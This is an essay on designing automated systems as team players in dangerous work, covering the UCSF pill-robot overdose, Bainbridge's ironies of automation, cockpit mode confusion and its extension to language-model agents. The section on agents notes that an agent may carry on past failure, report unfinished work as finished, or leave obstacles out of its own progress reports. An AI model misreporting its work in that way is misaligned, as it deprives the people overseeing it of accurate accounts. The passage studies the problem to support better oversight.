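# Designing machine agents as team players where failure can be grave

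## Why capable machines can be poor partners

Human-machine teaming is the study and design of automated systems that share work with people. Researchers developed it in aircraft cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, where machines do much of the routine work, people are responsible for the outcome, and mistakes can be fatal. They found that a machine can do its part well while the work as a whole goes badly, often because the people working with it cannot see what it is doing or cannot redirect it in time. These findings are now relevant to diagnostic software, robots, and language-model agents, which are programs that use a model trained on large amounts of text to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

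A hospital case from 2013 shows how this happens. Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he should have taken one 160 mg tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic. An input error turned the order into 38.5 tablets, or 6,160 mg, according to Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*. The prescribing software had alerts for such errors, but it raised so many, often over minor issues, that clinicians often overrode them. Both the physician and the pharmacist let the order through.

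From there the order went to a $7 million robot that picks pills off shelves and seals them in bar-coded packets. The hospital had stopped having pharmacists check the packets because the robot was so accurate, a pharmacist told Robert Wachter, the UCSF physician who later centered a book on the case, in a conversation quoted by the blog Rough Type. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose looked high. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. The bar-code scan confirmed the number. Garcia swallowed the pills. Hours later, GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports, he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

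After the initial slip, no component clearly malfunctioned. The robot packed what the order specified, and the scanner confirmed that the packet matched the order. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) describes staff who followed the order exactly as written because the electronic record listed that dose. Even so, Wachter says in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that hospitals are "far safer with computers than without them".

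A machine agent is an automated system, such as an autopilot or a language-model agent, that senses, decides and acts on its own for part of a task. The people and machine agents doing a piece of work form a joint system, which is judged by what they achieve together. By that test, the accuracy of the UCSF robot is irrelevant. An open environment, such as a hospital ward or the sky, is a setting where nobody can list every possible event in advance, so some situations fall outside what the designers planned for. In such settings, designers must account for brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance when events exceed the limits they designed for.

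Grave consequences change what a designer should aim for, because average performance is a poor guide when rare, odd cases cause most of the harm. Suppose an automatic check saves a nurse one minute on each of 10,000 doses. That saves about 167 hours, roughly a month of one person's work, but it counts for little if the same change lets through a single fatal overdose. Stopping the process when something goes wrong may not be an option either. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a machine can shut a process down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight must keep flying while someone works out what is wrong. She argued that if failures unfold within seconds, no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

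### Blaming the person at the controls

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, addressed complex, changing, open settings where mistakes are dangerous. They argued that many joint systems of people and machines perform adequately in such settings only because the people are resourceful and adapt to machine agents that neither communicate nor cooperate. When a joint system performs badly, however, people traditionally blame "human error". How well the system copes with hard problems depends on whether people and machines can coordinate and draw on the abilities and information that each has. Designers should therefore build observability and directability into a machine agent from the beginning. Observability is how well people can see what the agent is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the work. Directability is how easily people can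 change what the agent is doing while the work goes on.

The complaint about "human error" has strong support. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe work from 1947, after investigators had blamed pilots for a number of military crashes. Fitts and Jones studied how pilots read their instruments and worked their controls. They found that the design of the displays and the layout of the controls fairly often led pilots to misread a dial or operate the wrong control, especially when they were busy. The remedy was to redesign the cockpit. Investigators tend to settle on human error before they reach such findings, because they already know the outcome. In an experiment that Woods and Cook describe, anaesthetists judged accounts of identical care with either a bad or a neutral outcome, and they consistently rated the care substandard when the outcome was bad. People may judge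 Levitt's decision the same way now that they know about the seizure.

It is harder to show that people keep these systems working. Fitts and Jones did find that pilots often caught their own slips before any harm was done. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) cites a 2013 study in which commercial pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. Assuming about 100,000 commercial flights a day worldwide, that is 20,000 such situations. If even one in 10,000 of those would have ended in an accident without the pilots' intervention, pilots prevent two airline accidents every day. The familiar statistic that human error plays a part in over 80 percent of airline accidents omits the accidents pilots prevent, since it counts only flights that ended in one. In software operations, Nash (2024) coded 189 incident reports that involved automation and found that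 people had to step in to resolve 75 percent of the incidents.

These figures give some support to Christoffersen and Woods but do not settle the matter. The pilots were reporting on themselves. Nash's sample contains incidents that somebody thought worth writing up, so it probably misses faults that automation cleared silently. "Only because of the people" is a claim about what would happen without them, which none of these figures measure. It seems safe to make the more modest claim that people do a good deal of repair work that accident statistics do not record, and that designers lose this work if they remove those people or make the repair harder.

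Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012) argue in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* that designers should build the two properties in from the beginning, because the capacity for teamwork interacts deeply with a machine's decision algorithms and cannot be added later as a layer of screen widgets. Bainbridge had already given an example. If an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even where a more efficient method exists. If the operator cannot follow the method, adding a display later can do little to help.

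### Where the argument came from

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove him, yet leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. He can end up with an arbitrary collection of duties. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. A transfer of control or responsibility between machine and person during a task is called a handover, and automation reduces the person's readiness for it.

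She argues that physical skill decays without use, particularly the fine judgment of how far to move a control and when. A former expert who takes over after a long period of watching may make the process swing around its target instead of bringing it there smoothly, as he once did. He may then struggle to tell whether the fault or his own control is causing the swings. Knowledge decays too, because efficient recall depends on frequent use. A person in active control also keeps an up-to-date mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time.

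Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log is of limited help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, the plant installs the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment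 in operator training.

The argument applies mainly where a person must take over when the machine fails. It applies much less to a machine that reliably handles its own failures, and Bainbridge herself wanted automatic responses to very fast failures, whatever the investment. But the arrangement she described has spread well beyond industrial plants. The blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her paper to office work in which AI agents act and a human operator monitors them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that human variability is an asset, and that few of the standard remedies for human error would work without it.

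In the 1980s developers were building expert systems, programs that held specialists' knowledge and issued a diagnosis or a recommendation. In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods examined the role a hypothetical expert system would give its user. The machine controls the gathering of data, the user supplies it, the machine offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. That leaves the user two jobs, fetching data and filtering out bad answers. Very little research existed on how well people do the filtering. Woods suspected that it takes real expertise, which people acquire by solving such problems themselves, practice that the machine takes away.

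The user in this arrangement answers for the outcome and may, in principle, overrule the machine, but a wrong override can have such serious consequences that the user never risks one. Other users find grounds to distrust the machine and reject everything it produces. Woods called this a responsibility-authority double bind. Researchers now call it overreliance when someone follows a machine's wrong output although their own judgement would have been right. Levitt, who had doubts and set them aside, comes close to a pure example. Woods also quoted an account of circuit designers whose layout program finished everything except five unconnected wires. The engineer had to complete the layout without knowing why the program had placed anything where it did, which meant rethinking the entire problem from the start.

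Woods proposed judging such systems by joint performance. The person and the machine together should do better than either could alone, a result now known as complementarity. He found a hint of how to achieve this in studies of a university's computer advisory service. In the unsatisfactory consultations, the adviser asked for particular facts, considered them and gave an answer, often solving a related problem instead of the user's real one. In the better ones, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. On this view, a good machine adviser warns of side effects, reminds the user of a missing precondition or answers a "what if" question, and leaves the decision to the user.

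Both the plant and the expert system rest on a belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) rejects this belief. Its title mocks lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", a method of dividing tasks that dates from 1951. Later schemes, including levels of automation, kept much of its logic. Dekker and Woods argue that dividing tasks this way cannot work, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Bradshaw and colleagues compare this to letting a five-year-old help with the dishes, where the adult washes less but also has to mind the child.

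The pill robot fits this account well. It could replace a person at packing pills, and the hospital judged it more accurate. But a pharmacist who handles a packet also checks the dose. Nobody had listed that check as a task, so nobody noticed that it was lost when the robot took over the packing.

### What working together requires

Dekker and Woods thought the useful question was how to get people and machines to work well together. Woods and four co-authors gave a fuller answer in 2004, drawing on research into how people converse and coordinate. They focused on joint activity, a sustained set of actions in which what each party does depends on what the others do. Johnson and Vera illustrate the idea with a sheet of music played as a solo and then as a duet. The notes are the same, but the duet players must do extra work to stay together. Interdependence refers to the relationships through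 which parties manage what they need from one another. It is hard when one party must have something from the other, such as a turn with a shared resource. It is soft when one party could offer something useful but not essential, such as a warning or a progress update.

Joint activity among people has four requirements. The most fundamental is the Basic Compact, the usually unspoken agreement to work together, keep coordinating, and give notice before dropping out. Motorists keep such a compact even with strangers. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the emergency lights so that other drivers know not to expect ordinary behaviour.

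Predictability is how well each party can anticipate the other's actions and plan its own around them. Skilled crews acquire it through long experience together, while organisations with high staff turnover have to rely on written procedures. Directability applies among people much as it does to machines. Each party must be able to redirect the others as conditions and priorities change, and must respond when redirected.

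Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and know they share. Parties can have the same information without knowing that they share it. During one army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large display that the whole staff could see, but the brigade commander could not tell whether a particular officer had noticed it. He had to do an aide's work and telephone to make sure.

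From these requirements the 2004 paper derived ten challenges for anyone who wants to make a machine agent a team player.

| No. | Challenge | What it asks of the machine agent or its designers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic Compact | Keep to the agreement to work together, and signal when it cannot do its part |
| 2 | Adequate models | Track what the others intend and whether they are in difficulty |
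| 3 | Predictability | Act in ways people can anticipate, and anticipate theirs |
| 4 | Directability | Let people adjust its behaviour and its limits as the work proceeds |
| 5 | Revealing status and intentions | Make its state, targets and next actions obvious |
| 6 | Interpreting signals | Pick up what people's words, pauses and pace indicate |
| 7 | Goal negotiation | Take part in revising goals when the situation changes |
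| 8 | Collaboration | Treat every plan as provisional and open to joint revision |
| 9 | Attention management | Direct people to what matters without flooding them |
| 10 | Cost control | Keep down the time and effort that coordination takes |

Some of the ten challenges conflict. A machine that adapts to an operator's working style may meet the second challenge but make the third harder to meet, because its behavior keeps changing. Every signal that informs people also takes some of their time. The list gives no way to weigh the challenges against each other or to measure any of them, so it is more useful as a checklist for designers than as a theory that an experiment could refute.

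### Tool or teammate

The obvious objection is that a machine is not a teammate, and that calling it one does harm. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued this for decades. In 1997 he held several public debates with Pattie Maes of MIT, who wanted software agents that use knowledge of a user's interests to take the initiative. Shneiderman wanted software that its users understand and control, as he recalls in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from one of his books, he responds to the ten challenges by arguing that human teammates are very different from computers. He prefers the term "tele-bots", meaning devices under human control.

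Much of Shneiderman's worry about calling machines "teammates" concerns responsibility. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, explains that the word suggests people and machines share agency, which leaves it unclear who answers for a result, whereas "supertool", the word he favours, leaves control with a person. He also thinks the teammate metaphor misleads designers. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) quotes his complaint that it seems to encourage them to emulate human abilities when they should exploit what computers distinctively do well.

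Calling a machine a teammate may also affect its users. In a laboratory experiment with 56 people, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996, *Can computers be teammates?*) found that participants treated a computer as part of their team once the experimenters told them that they and the computer depended on each other. If being told is enough, a label can lead people to trust a machine without evidence that it is trustworthy. By 2007 Nass was among the sceptics, arguing with a colleague that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, that they may therefore prove untrustworthy, and that human teams will reject them. They inferred this from research on human teams, and their standard was demanding, since plenty of useful cooperation happens without a sense of self on both sides.

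*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* reports that defenders of the teaming view respond by accusing the tool camp of confusing "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". A machine can cooperate with people on interdependent problems, and its designers can owe those people observability and fair warning, without anyone supposing that the machine is a person. The 2004 paper supports this reading. It states that no automation foreseeable at the time could enter fully into a Basic Compact, and it compares the hoped-for agents to a young child or a novice.

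Treating AI as a tool has its own drawbacks. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes how an organisation that takes this idea seriously would train people when the system arrives, but then set aside no time for them to ask colleagues whether a warning is apt or what reasoning might lie behind it. This keeps effort low, but may leave each user alone with a system too complex for one person to understand.

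The Garcia case suggests that calling a machine a tool or a teammate matters less than either side supposes. UCSF bought the pill robot as a highly accurate tool, and there is no sign that anyone there thought of it as a colleague. Responsibility still blurred, because each confirmation made the next person's doubts seem unnecessary. Shneiderman asks for clear responsibility, predictable results and human control, and a designer could meet those demands and most of the ten challenges with the same machine. The two camps disagree mainly over initiative, meaning whether a machine should interrupt or question a goal without being asked. In dangerous work, the case for some initiative is strong. The scanner in the Garcia case only confirmed a match, and that confirmation helped persuade a doubtful nurse. This supports adding particular functions, but it does not shift any accountability onto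 the machine.

Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025 in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* and reached a similar conclusion. They found that human-AI teaming works best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust how much they delegate as a task moves through its phases. They also write that AI should count as a "genuine teammate" and no longer as a tool, but this does not follow from that finding. The literature is very mixed and they did not grade the quality of the individual studies, which limits how reliable their conclusion is.

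### What language models have changed

"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player'" describes the machines of 2004, which took language literally, missed nuance, anticipated poorly and could seldom interpret an operator's signals. Bradshaw and colleagues published a similar list in 2012, writing that machines have little sensitivity to context or change beyond the categories their builders gave them, and need people to keep them aligned with the world.

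Much of this is out of date. A language-model agent can take an instruction in ordinary words, work out what the person probably meant, ask when the meaning is unclear, suggest a different goal, and revise its plan partway through the job. It also does not depend on categories that a programmer defined beforehand. Interpreting signals, negotiating goals and planning collaboratively seemed remote in 2004, but machines have progressed most in these areas, at least when they communicate through text or speech. Difficulty with conversation is largely gone as a barrier to teamwork, but it was not the only barrier.

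The Basic Compact requires an agent to give notice before dropping out. To do that, the agent has to detect that it is failing, and a capable one can carry on past that point or report unfinished work as finished. Predictability has arguably become harder to secure, since a small change of wording can send the same agent down a different path, and a new version of the model can behave differently from the one users had learned to work with. Common ground remains uneven because the agent has only the information that people and instruments have given it. It cannot take into account that the night nurse never saw a message unless somebody has told it. The tenth challenge has also taken a new form, because an agent can write explanations much faster than anyone can read them.

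It is hard to say how serious these remaining limits are, because research has concentrated elsewhere. The studies in Kargarnovin and colleagues' review examined performance most often, followed by trust, and looked at team processes less often. Fluency and observability do seem to be clearly separate properties, since an agent's account of its own work is one more output and can read well but be wrong. A supervisor who has only that account is in roughly the same position as Levitt with the scanner, who had a confirmation but could not see what produced it.

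## Showing people what the machine is doing and will do next

Levitt's scanner confirmed that the packet matched the order, but she needed to know whether the order made sense. A display can be accurate and still leave a person unable to judge what is happening. Observability, as Christoffersen and Woods use the term, includes what the machine will do next. A display shows part of the machine's current state and target. A busy person glances at it and combines what they notice with what they already believe about the machine to form an expectation of what it will do. Whether that expectation turns out to be right matters more than whether a value appears on the screen, but it is harder to check.

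Airliners are the best-studied example. A flight management system is a set of computers that can fly a route the pilots have entered. Pilots use a panel of knobs and buttons to set immediate targets, such as a heading or an altitude. They also instruct the system through a keyboard unit with a small screen that gives access to many pages of route data. Abbreviations on the main flight instrument show what the system is doing. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that all the necessary data may be in the cockpit, but finding, combining and interpreting them in the time available can be demanding.

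Pilots can miss information directly in front of them. In one simulator study, experimenters cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indication and the guidance bars vanished from the instrument the pilots were watching, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. The instrument had correctly shown the failure by removing the symbols, but people are poor at noticing when something disappears.

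A visible symbol can also be ambiguous. On some aircraft, pilots enter a rate of descent and an angle of descent through the same window, and the two numbers look almost alike. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes how this contributed to the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew wanted a glide path of about three degrees, but the autopilot treated their entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a three-degree path requires a descent of only about 740 feet per minute, less than a quarter of that rate.

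### Modes, and changes nobody ordered

The Strasbourg crew had the automation in the wrong mode. A mode is a setting that determines what an automated system controls and how it responds to input. The same input can therefore have different effects in different modes. Mode awareness is a person's ability to track the current mode and anticipate what the system will do in it. When the system does something its users did not expect, researchers call it an automation surprise.

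Modern aircraft have many modes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics It Ought to Be in Pictures* (2000) counts 11 for engine thrust, 17 for the vertical flight path and 10 for the lateral path in one airliner, plus three combined modes for landing. If any thrust mode could occur with any vertical and any lateral mode, there would be 1,870 combinations. The logic excludes many of these, but pilots then have to know which ones. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to mistaking the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and having difficulty with prediction.

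With a simple device such as an early word processor, the mode changes only when the user changes it. A flight management system also changes mode when it reaches a target, or when it has to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Consider a crew on a Boeing 737-300 who choose vertical speed mode and ask for a climb of 2,500 feet per minute at 280 knots. (The numbers here are illustrative.)

1. The system pitches the nose to hold the climb rate, and the automatic throttle adds thrust to hold the speed.
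2. As the air thins, the engines reach their limit. The system keeps the climb rate, so the aircraft starts to lose speed.
3. When the speed falls too far, the system switches to level change mode, which gives priority to a safe airspeed. It lowers the nose.
4. The climb rate drops to, say, 900 feet per minute. Nobody has touched a control, and the only direct sign of the change is that a few letters on the instrument are different.

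The crew may first learn of the change by noticing that the aircraft has almost stopped climbing. If they had promised air traffic control to climb another 5,000 feet within two minutes, they will now need about five and a half. At a ground speed of 420 knots, they will reach that altitude about 25 nautical miles past the expected point, possibly in the path of other traffic. The change is sensible because it keeps the aircraft from flying dangerously slowly. But if the crew had seen it coming, they could have chosen a gentler climb or warned the controller.

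Less benign changes have contributed to fatal accidents. Sarter and Woods discuss the 1990 crash of an Airbus at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had previously set. Within that band, the selection also put the aircraft into open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the system holds speed by pointing the nose down. The system also ignored altitude limits the crew had programmed earlier. On Sarter and Woods's reading, the pilot did not know he was inside the band, so he had no reason to check for a new mode. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

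An aircraft's behaviour doesn't always reveal its cause. At Nagoya in 1994, Olson writes, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged a mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots kept trying to land while the autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb. They could feel that the aircraft was hard to control but couldn't work out that the autopilot was responsible, and 264 people died in the crash.

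### What pilots could follow

In the late 1980s, the researcher Earl Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots about their automation. About 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft said the automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent said there were modes and features they did not understand. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Of the problems these pilots described, 28 involved mode changes that nobody had commanded, most often the switch out of vertical speed mode. Another 38 involved the logic the system uses to calculate and fly a descent.

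One of those reports shows how an old entry can cause trouble much later. A controller had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew forgot to change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent would begin, the aircraft stayed level. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its calculated path, which triggered an alert at air traffic control.

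Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with a story to tell were probably more likely to reply. The survey is therefore good evidence of what kinds of surprise occur, but not of how often they occur. Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the aircraft during 15 simulator sessions. The crews learned the routine operations quickly, but many pilots still had trouble with complex or unfamiliar situations in the last sessions.

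Sarter and Woods recruited 20 pilots, 14 with experience on the 737-300 and six about to finish training for it. Each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as the other pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers built in events to expose gaps in the pilots' understanding, and asked questions during quiet stretches. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with each of five routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had problems with each of seven other tasks.

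Just before takeoff, for instance, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle is still driving the engines to full takeoff thrust, so a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect it, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and one of the four who included it thought it was simply standard procedure. All six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots could not correctly say what would happen if they demanded too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, so 11 of the 20 would not have foreseen the mode change in the example above. One participant said afterwards that they had never realized they did not know this.

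The pilots only described how they would abandon the takeoff, and a pilot who felt the levers move forward might well have held them back. The sample was also small and confined to one type of aircraft. But the failures seem too widespread to blame on a few weak pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that poor feedback had also kept the pilots from discovering the gaps in their knowledge. A pilot can work for years with a few familiar modes and learn little from the display about how the others behave.

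A later study supports the view that experience alone does not fix this. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written accounts of automation that was working properly but did something unexpected, and asked them to explain why; 178 of the questionnaires were usable. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam that lines it up with the runway, a mistake that a person flying by hand could also make, 83 percent of pilots gave only sound explanations. When an aircraft missed an altitude restriction on a programmed descent, only 21 percent did, because the explanation depended on calculations that the computer does not show. Neither flight hours nor experience with automation predicted who did well.

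The early studies all concerned Boeing aircraft of one generation, and a newer design might have solved the problem. Sarter and Woods therefore studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority. They first asked its pilots what had surprised them about the system and how they monitored it. They then ran a full-mission simulation, in which pilots fly a complete, realistic flight. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports that mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also appeared to step in late, or not at all, more often than in the earlier studies when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest this may be because the A320's systems act more independently and affect one another more. When a machine can carry out a long sequence by itself, losing track of it can lead to trouble even if the person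 takes no wrong action.

### Why highlighting a change is not enough

The usual remedy is to highlight each new mode, for example with a box around its abbreviation for a few seconds. Boeing used a green box, but its research indicated that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of the changes, according to a 2004 paper by Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). Rosenkrans does not give the number of pilots or the conditions, so the figure is best read as a sign that misses are common. He also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers made the vertical mode change without a command. The display showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed significantly from their intended flight path.

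An eye-tracking study helps to explain this. Researchers recorded where 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a demanding one-hour flight in a full simulator. The pilots checked speed, altitude and other basic values far more than the mode indications. They frequently failed to verify modes they had selected themselves, and they often missed automatic changes. Sometimes they looked at the indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, warn more generally that people may look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. A brighter box might help pilots notice the indication, but it does little to help them understand it.

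Rosenkrans's article also includes a report, filed in December 2007, by the captain of a 737-700 whose crew missed a mode change. The aircraft was turning to a heading when it hit another aircraft's wake turbulence, and the system dropped out of the mode that would have stopped the turn. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control gave them a corrective heading, by which time they were about 70 degrees off course.

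US regulators have treated mode awareness as a safety problem for decades. In 2004 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described poor awareness of modes and mode changes as "a significant safety vulnerability". Two years later it amended its design rule for these systems for the first time since 1964. In its guidance, the FAA recommends an attention-getting signal, such as boxing and flashing for about ten seconds, when a waiting mode becomes active. Given the Boeing figure, such a signal is probably a minimum.

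In 2006 a joint government and industry group began a broad review of how crews manage the flight path with modern systems. The group said in an interim statement that design and training had improved greatly over the previous decade, but that incident reports suggested crews still had difficulty using the automation. The review was due to finish in 2009, but the Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *OUFPMS Report* (2013) did not reach the FAA until September 2013. It contained 29 findings and 18 recommendations drawn from safety and operational data.

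Olson credits cockpit automation with much of the improvement in flight safety and efficiency, and puts the accident rate in the late 1990s at under two per million departures. Crews catch most surprises before they do any harm, but the surprises tend to come during climbs, descents and approaches, when crews have the least time to sort them out.

### Redesigning a mode display

Christoffersen and Woods, and also Dekker and Woods, set out three principles for displays that would make a machine agent easier to follow. A display should be event-based, highlighting changes and not just current values. It should be future-oriented, so people can anticipate what will happen and know where to look next. It should also be pattern-based, so they can see at a glance that something is abnormal without calculating it or piecing it together from separate readings.

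The climb in vertical speed mode is a good test of these principles. On the existing display, the crew sees one abbreviation replace another. That small change is enough when a pilot presses a button and gets the mode they asked for. When the system changes mode by itself, a redesigned display would state the change and the reason in words, such as "climb rate reduced to protect speed". It would keep the message there until a pilot acknowledged it, because a ten-second flash is easy to miss when a pilot is talking to a controller.

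It would be better still to warn them before the switch. The system knows the current speed, the speed at which it will change mode, and how quickly the aircraft is slowing. The time remaining is

time to mode change = (current speed − speed at which the mode changes) ÷ rate of speed loss

An aircraft flying at 280 knots and losing half a knot per second will reach the 240-knot threshold in 80 seconds. The crew could use that time to choose a gentler climb or tell the controller that they will not make the altitude.

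A side view of the flight would show the pattern, with the predicted path as a line and the required altitude as a gate. At 2,500 feet per minute, the line passes through the gate. As the mode change approaches, the line bends and passes under the gate. The pilot can see that the aircraft will be too low without remembering the rules of either mode or dividing feet by minutes. *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) describes a display of this general kind that Vakil built at MIT in response to mode awareness problems.

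A predicted path drawn on a screen looks certain, but it depends on the wind, the aircraft's weight and whatever the crew has entered. In the case of the forgotten cruise altitude, the crew trusted a descent point that the aircraft then flew past. The line should therefore stop, or change its appearance, where it depends on a condition that has not yet been met. Designers also need to know which mode changes exist. Rosenkrans describes how researchers at NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used software to explore the possible combinations in a simplified model of one system. Even with a partial analysis, they found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored and missing feedback about the current mode.

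Cockpits have been slow to adopt such ideas, in large part because of cost. Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, explains that manufacturers want pilots to move between versions of an aircraft under the same licence, and want to avoid certification risk and extra training. He proposes an additional "interpreter" display that airlines could fit to existing aircraft without changing the original instruments. It would show in simple graphics what the automation is actually doing and what it will do next.

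### Agents that report on their own work

Language-model agents have modes too. Many coding agents have one setting in which they only propose changes to files and another in which they make them without asking. A request to "clean up this folder" is harmless in the first setting but may delete something important in the second. Agents can also change how they work without being told to. When a conversation grows too long, an agent may replace the earlier part with a summary and lose an instruction that was in it. When a tool fails, it may switch to another that works less well. If the screen shows only a stream of activity, the user discovers the change from its result, as the crew did when their aircraft stopped climbing.

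Most agents log what they do, so the data are available, as flight data are in a cockpit. But an agent that takes 400 steps and logs 150 words for each would produce 60,000 words, which would take more than four hours to read at 240 words a minute. Users therefore depend on progress reports, which are short but usually written by the agent itself.

A progress report may omit an obstacle that blocked the work, such as a missing file. In dangerous work, such an omission can matter more than a visible mistake. Suppose an agent compiles a patient's medication history from three hospital record systems, and one of them does not respond. A summary of the other two could be accurate and still omit a serious allergy. Instructing the agent to report obstacles takes little effort and is worthwhile, but it works only if the agent recognises the obstacle and follows the instruction. The software that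 runs the agent can provide a more independent check, because it handles every request for a file or record and can note whether the request succeeded. It can use that information to generate a line such as "2 of 3 record systems searched", which does not depend on the agent's account. The screen should also clearly mark the missing system, since a blank space is easy to overlook.

This check can detect that a file failed to open, but not that the agent misunderstood the question or settled for a weaker method that produced no error. To catch those problems, a user needs to see what the agent intends to do. Showing a plan before the agent acts is the closest equivalent to the predicted flight path, and it lets the user spot a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct. But a plan goes out of date as soon as the agent departs from it. A useful display would keep the original plan in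 view, mark the steps the agent has added, skipped or changed, and highlight the next step that can't be undone.

The case for these displays rests mainly on an imperfect analogy with the cockpit. A flight management system follows fixed rules, so engineers can calculate when it will change mode. Nobody can calculate what a language model will do, and its stated plan is weaker evidence. Pilots also train for months on one system, while someone using an agent may have had no training. Both differences suggest that agent displays should rely more on records of what has happened and less on prediction.

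### The risk of showing too much

One objection to showing people more is that they already have too much to look at. Sarter and Woods themselves stress that technology has become far better at producing data than people are at digesting it, and that interpreting mode indications adds to pilots' work when they are busiest. Someone who supervises several agents has the same problem. If five agents each send an update every two minutes, one arrives every 24 seconds, and the person reading them will get little else done. Extra messages cause other problems too, since alarms interrupt people and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

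The objection holds for displays that simply add information, but it applies less to the three principles, which should reduce the work of interpretation. In the redesigned cockpit, routine mode changes become quieter and one picture replaces several readings. For the 400-step agent, a list of a dozen departures from the plan, at 40 words each, would take about two minutes to read. But somebody has to decide in advance which events belong on the list, and in an open environment they will sometimes choose wrongly. People should therefore still be able to open the full log, and each item on the list should link to the part of the log it came from.

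Designers can also give the machine less behaviour that needs explaining. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal for a completely new system with only seven modes, which would cover everything from taxiing to landing and have labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can simplify the automation very much. They argue that it has to be complex because it operates in a complex and changing environment with little help from the pilot, and that pilots need a deeper understanding of how it works. Both positions have some merit, but much of the complexity in these cases seems avoidable. For example, flying an aircraft does not require that selecting a lower altitude have a different effect within 200 feet of a previous target. Similarly, an agent that stops when a record system is unavailable is easier to follow than one with several undisclosed ways of carrying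 on, although stopping has its own dangers when the work cannot wait.

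## Letting people redirect the machine during the task

A display that warned the 737 crew of the coming mode change would have helped only because they could also act on the warning, by asking for a gentler climb while leaving the rest of the automation running. Directability depends on controls like this, which let people change part of what a machine is doing.

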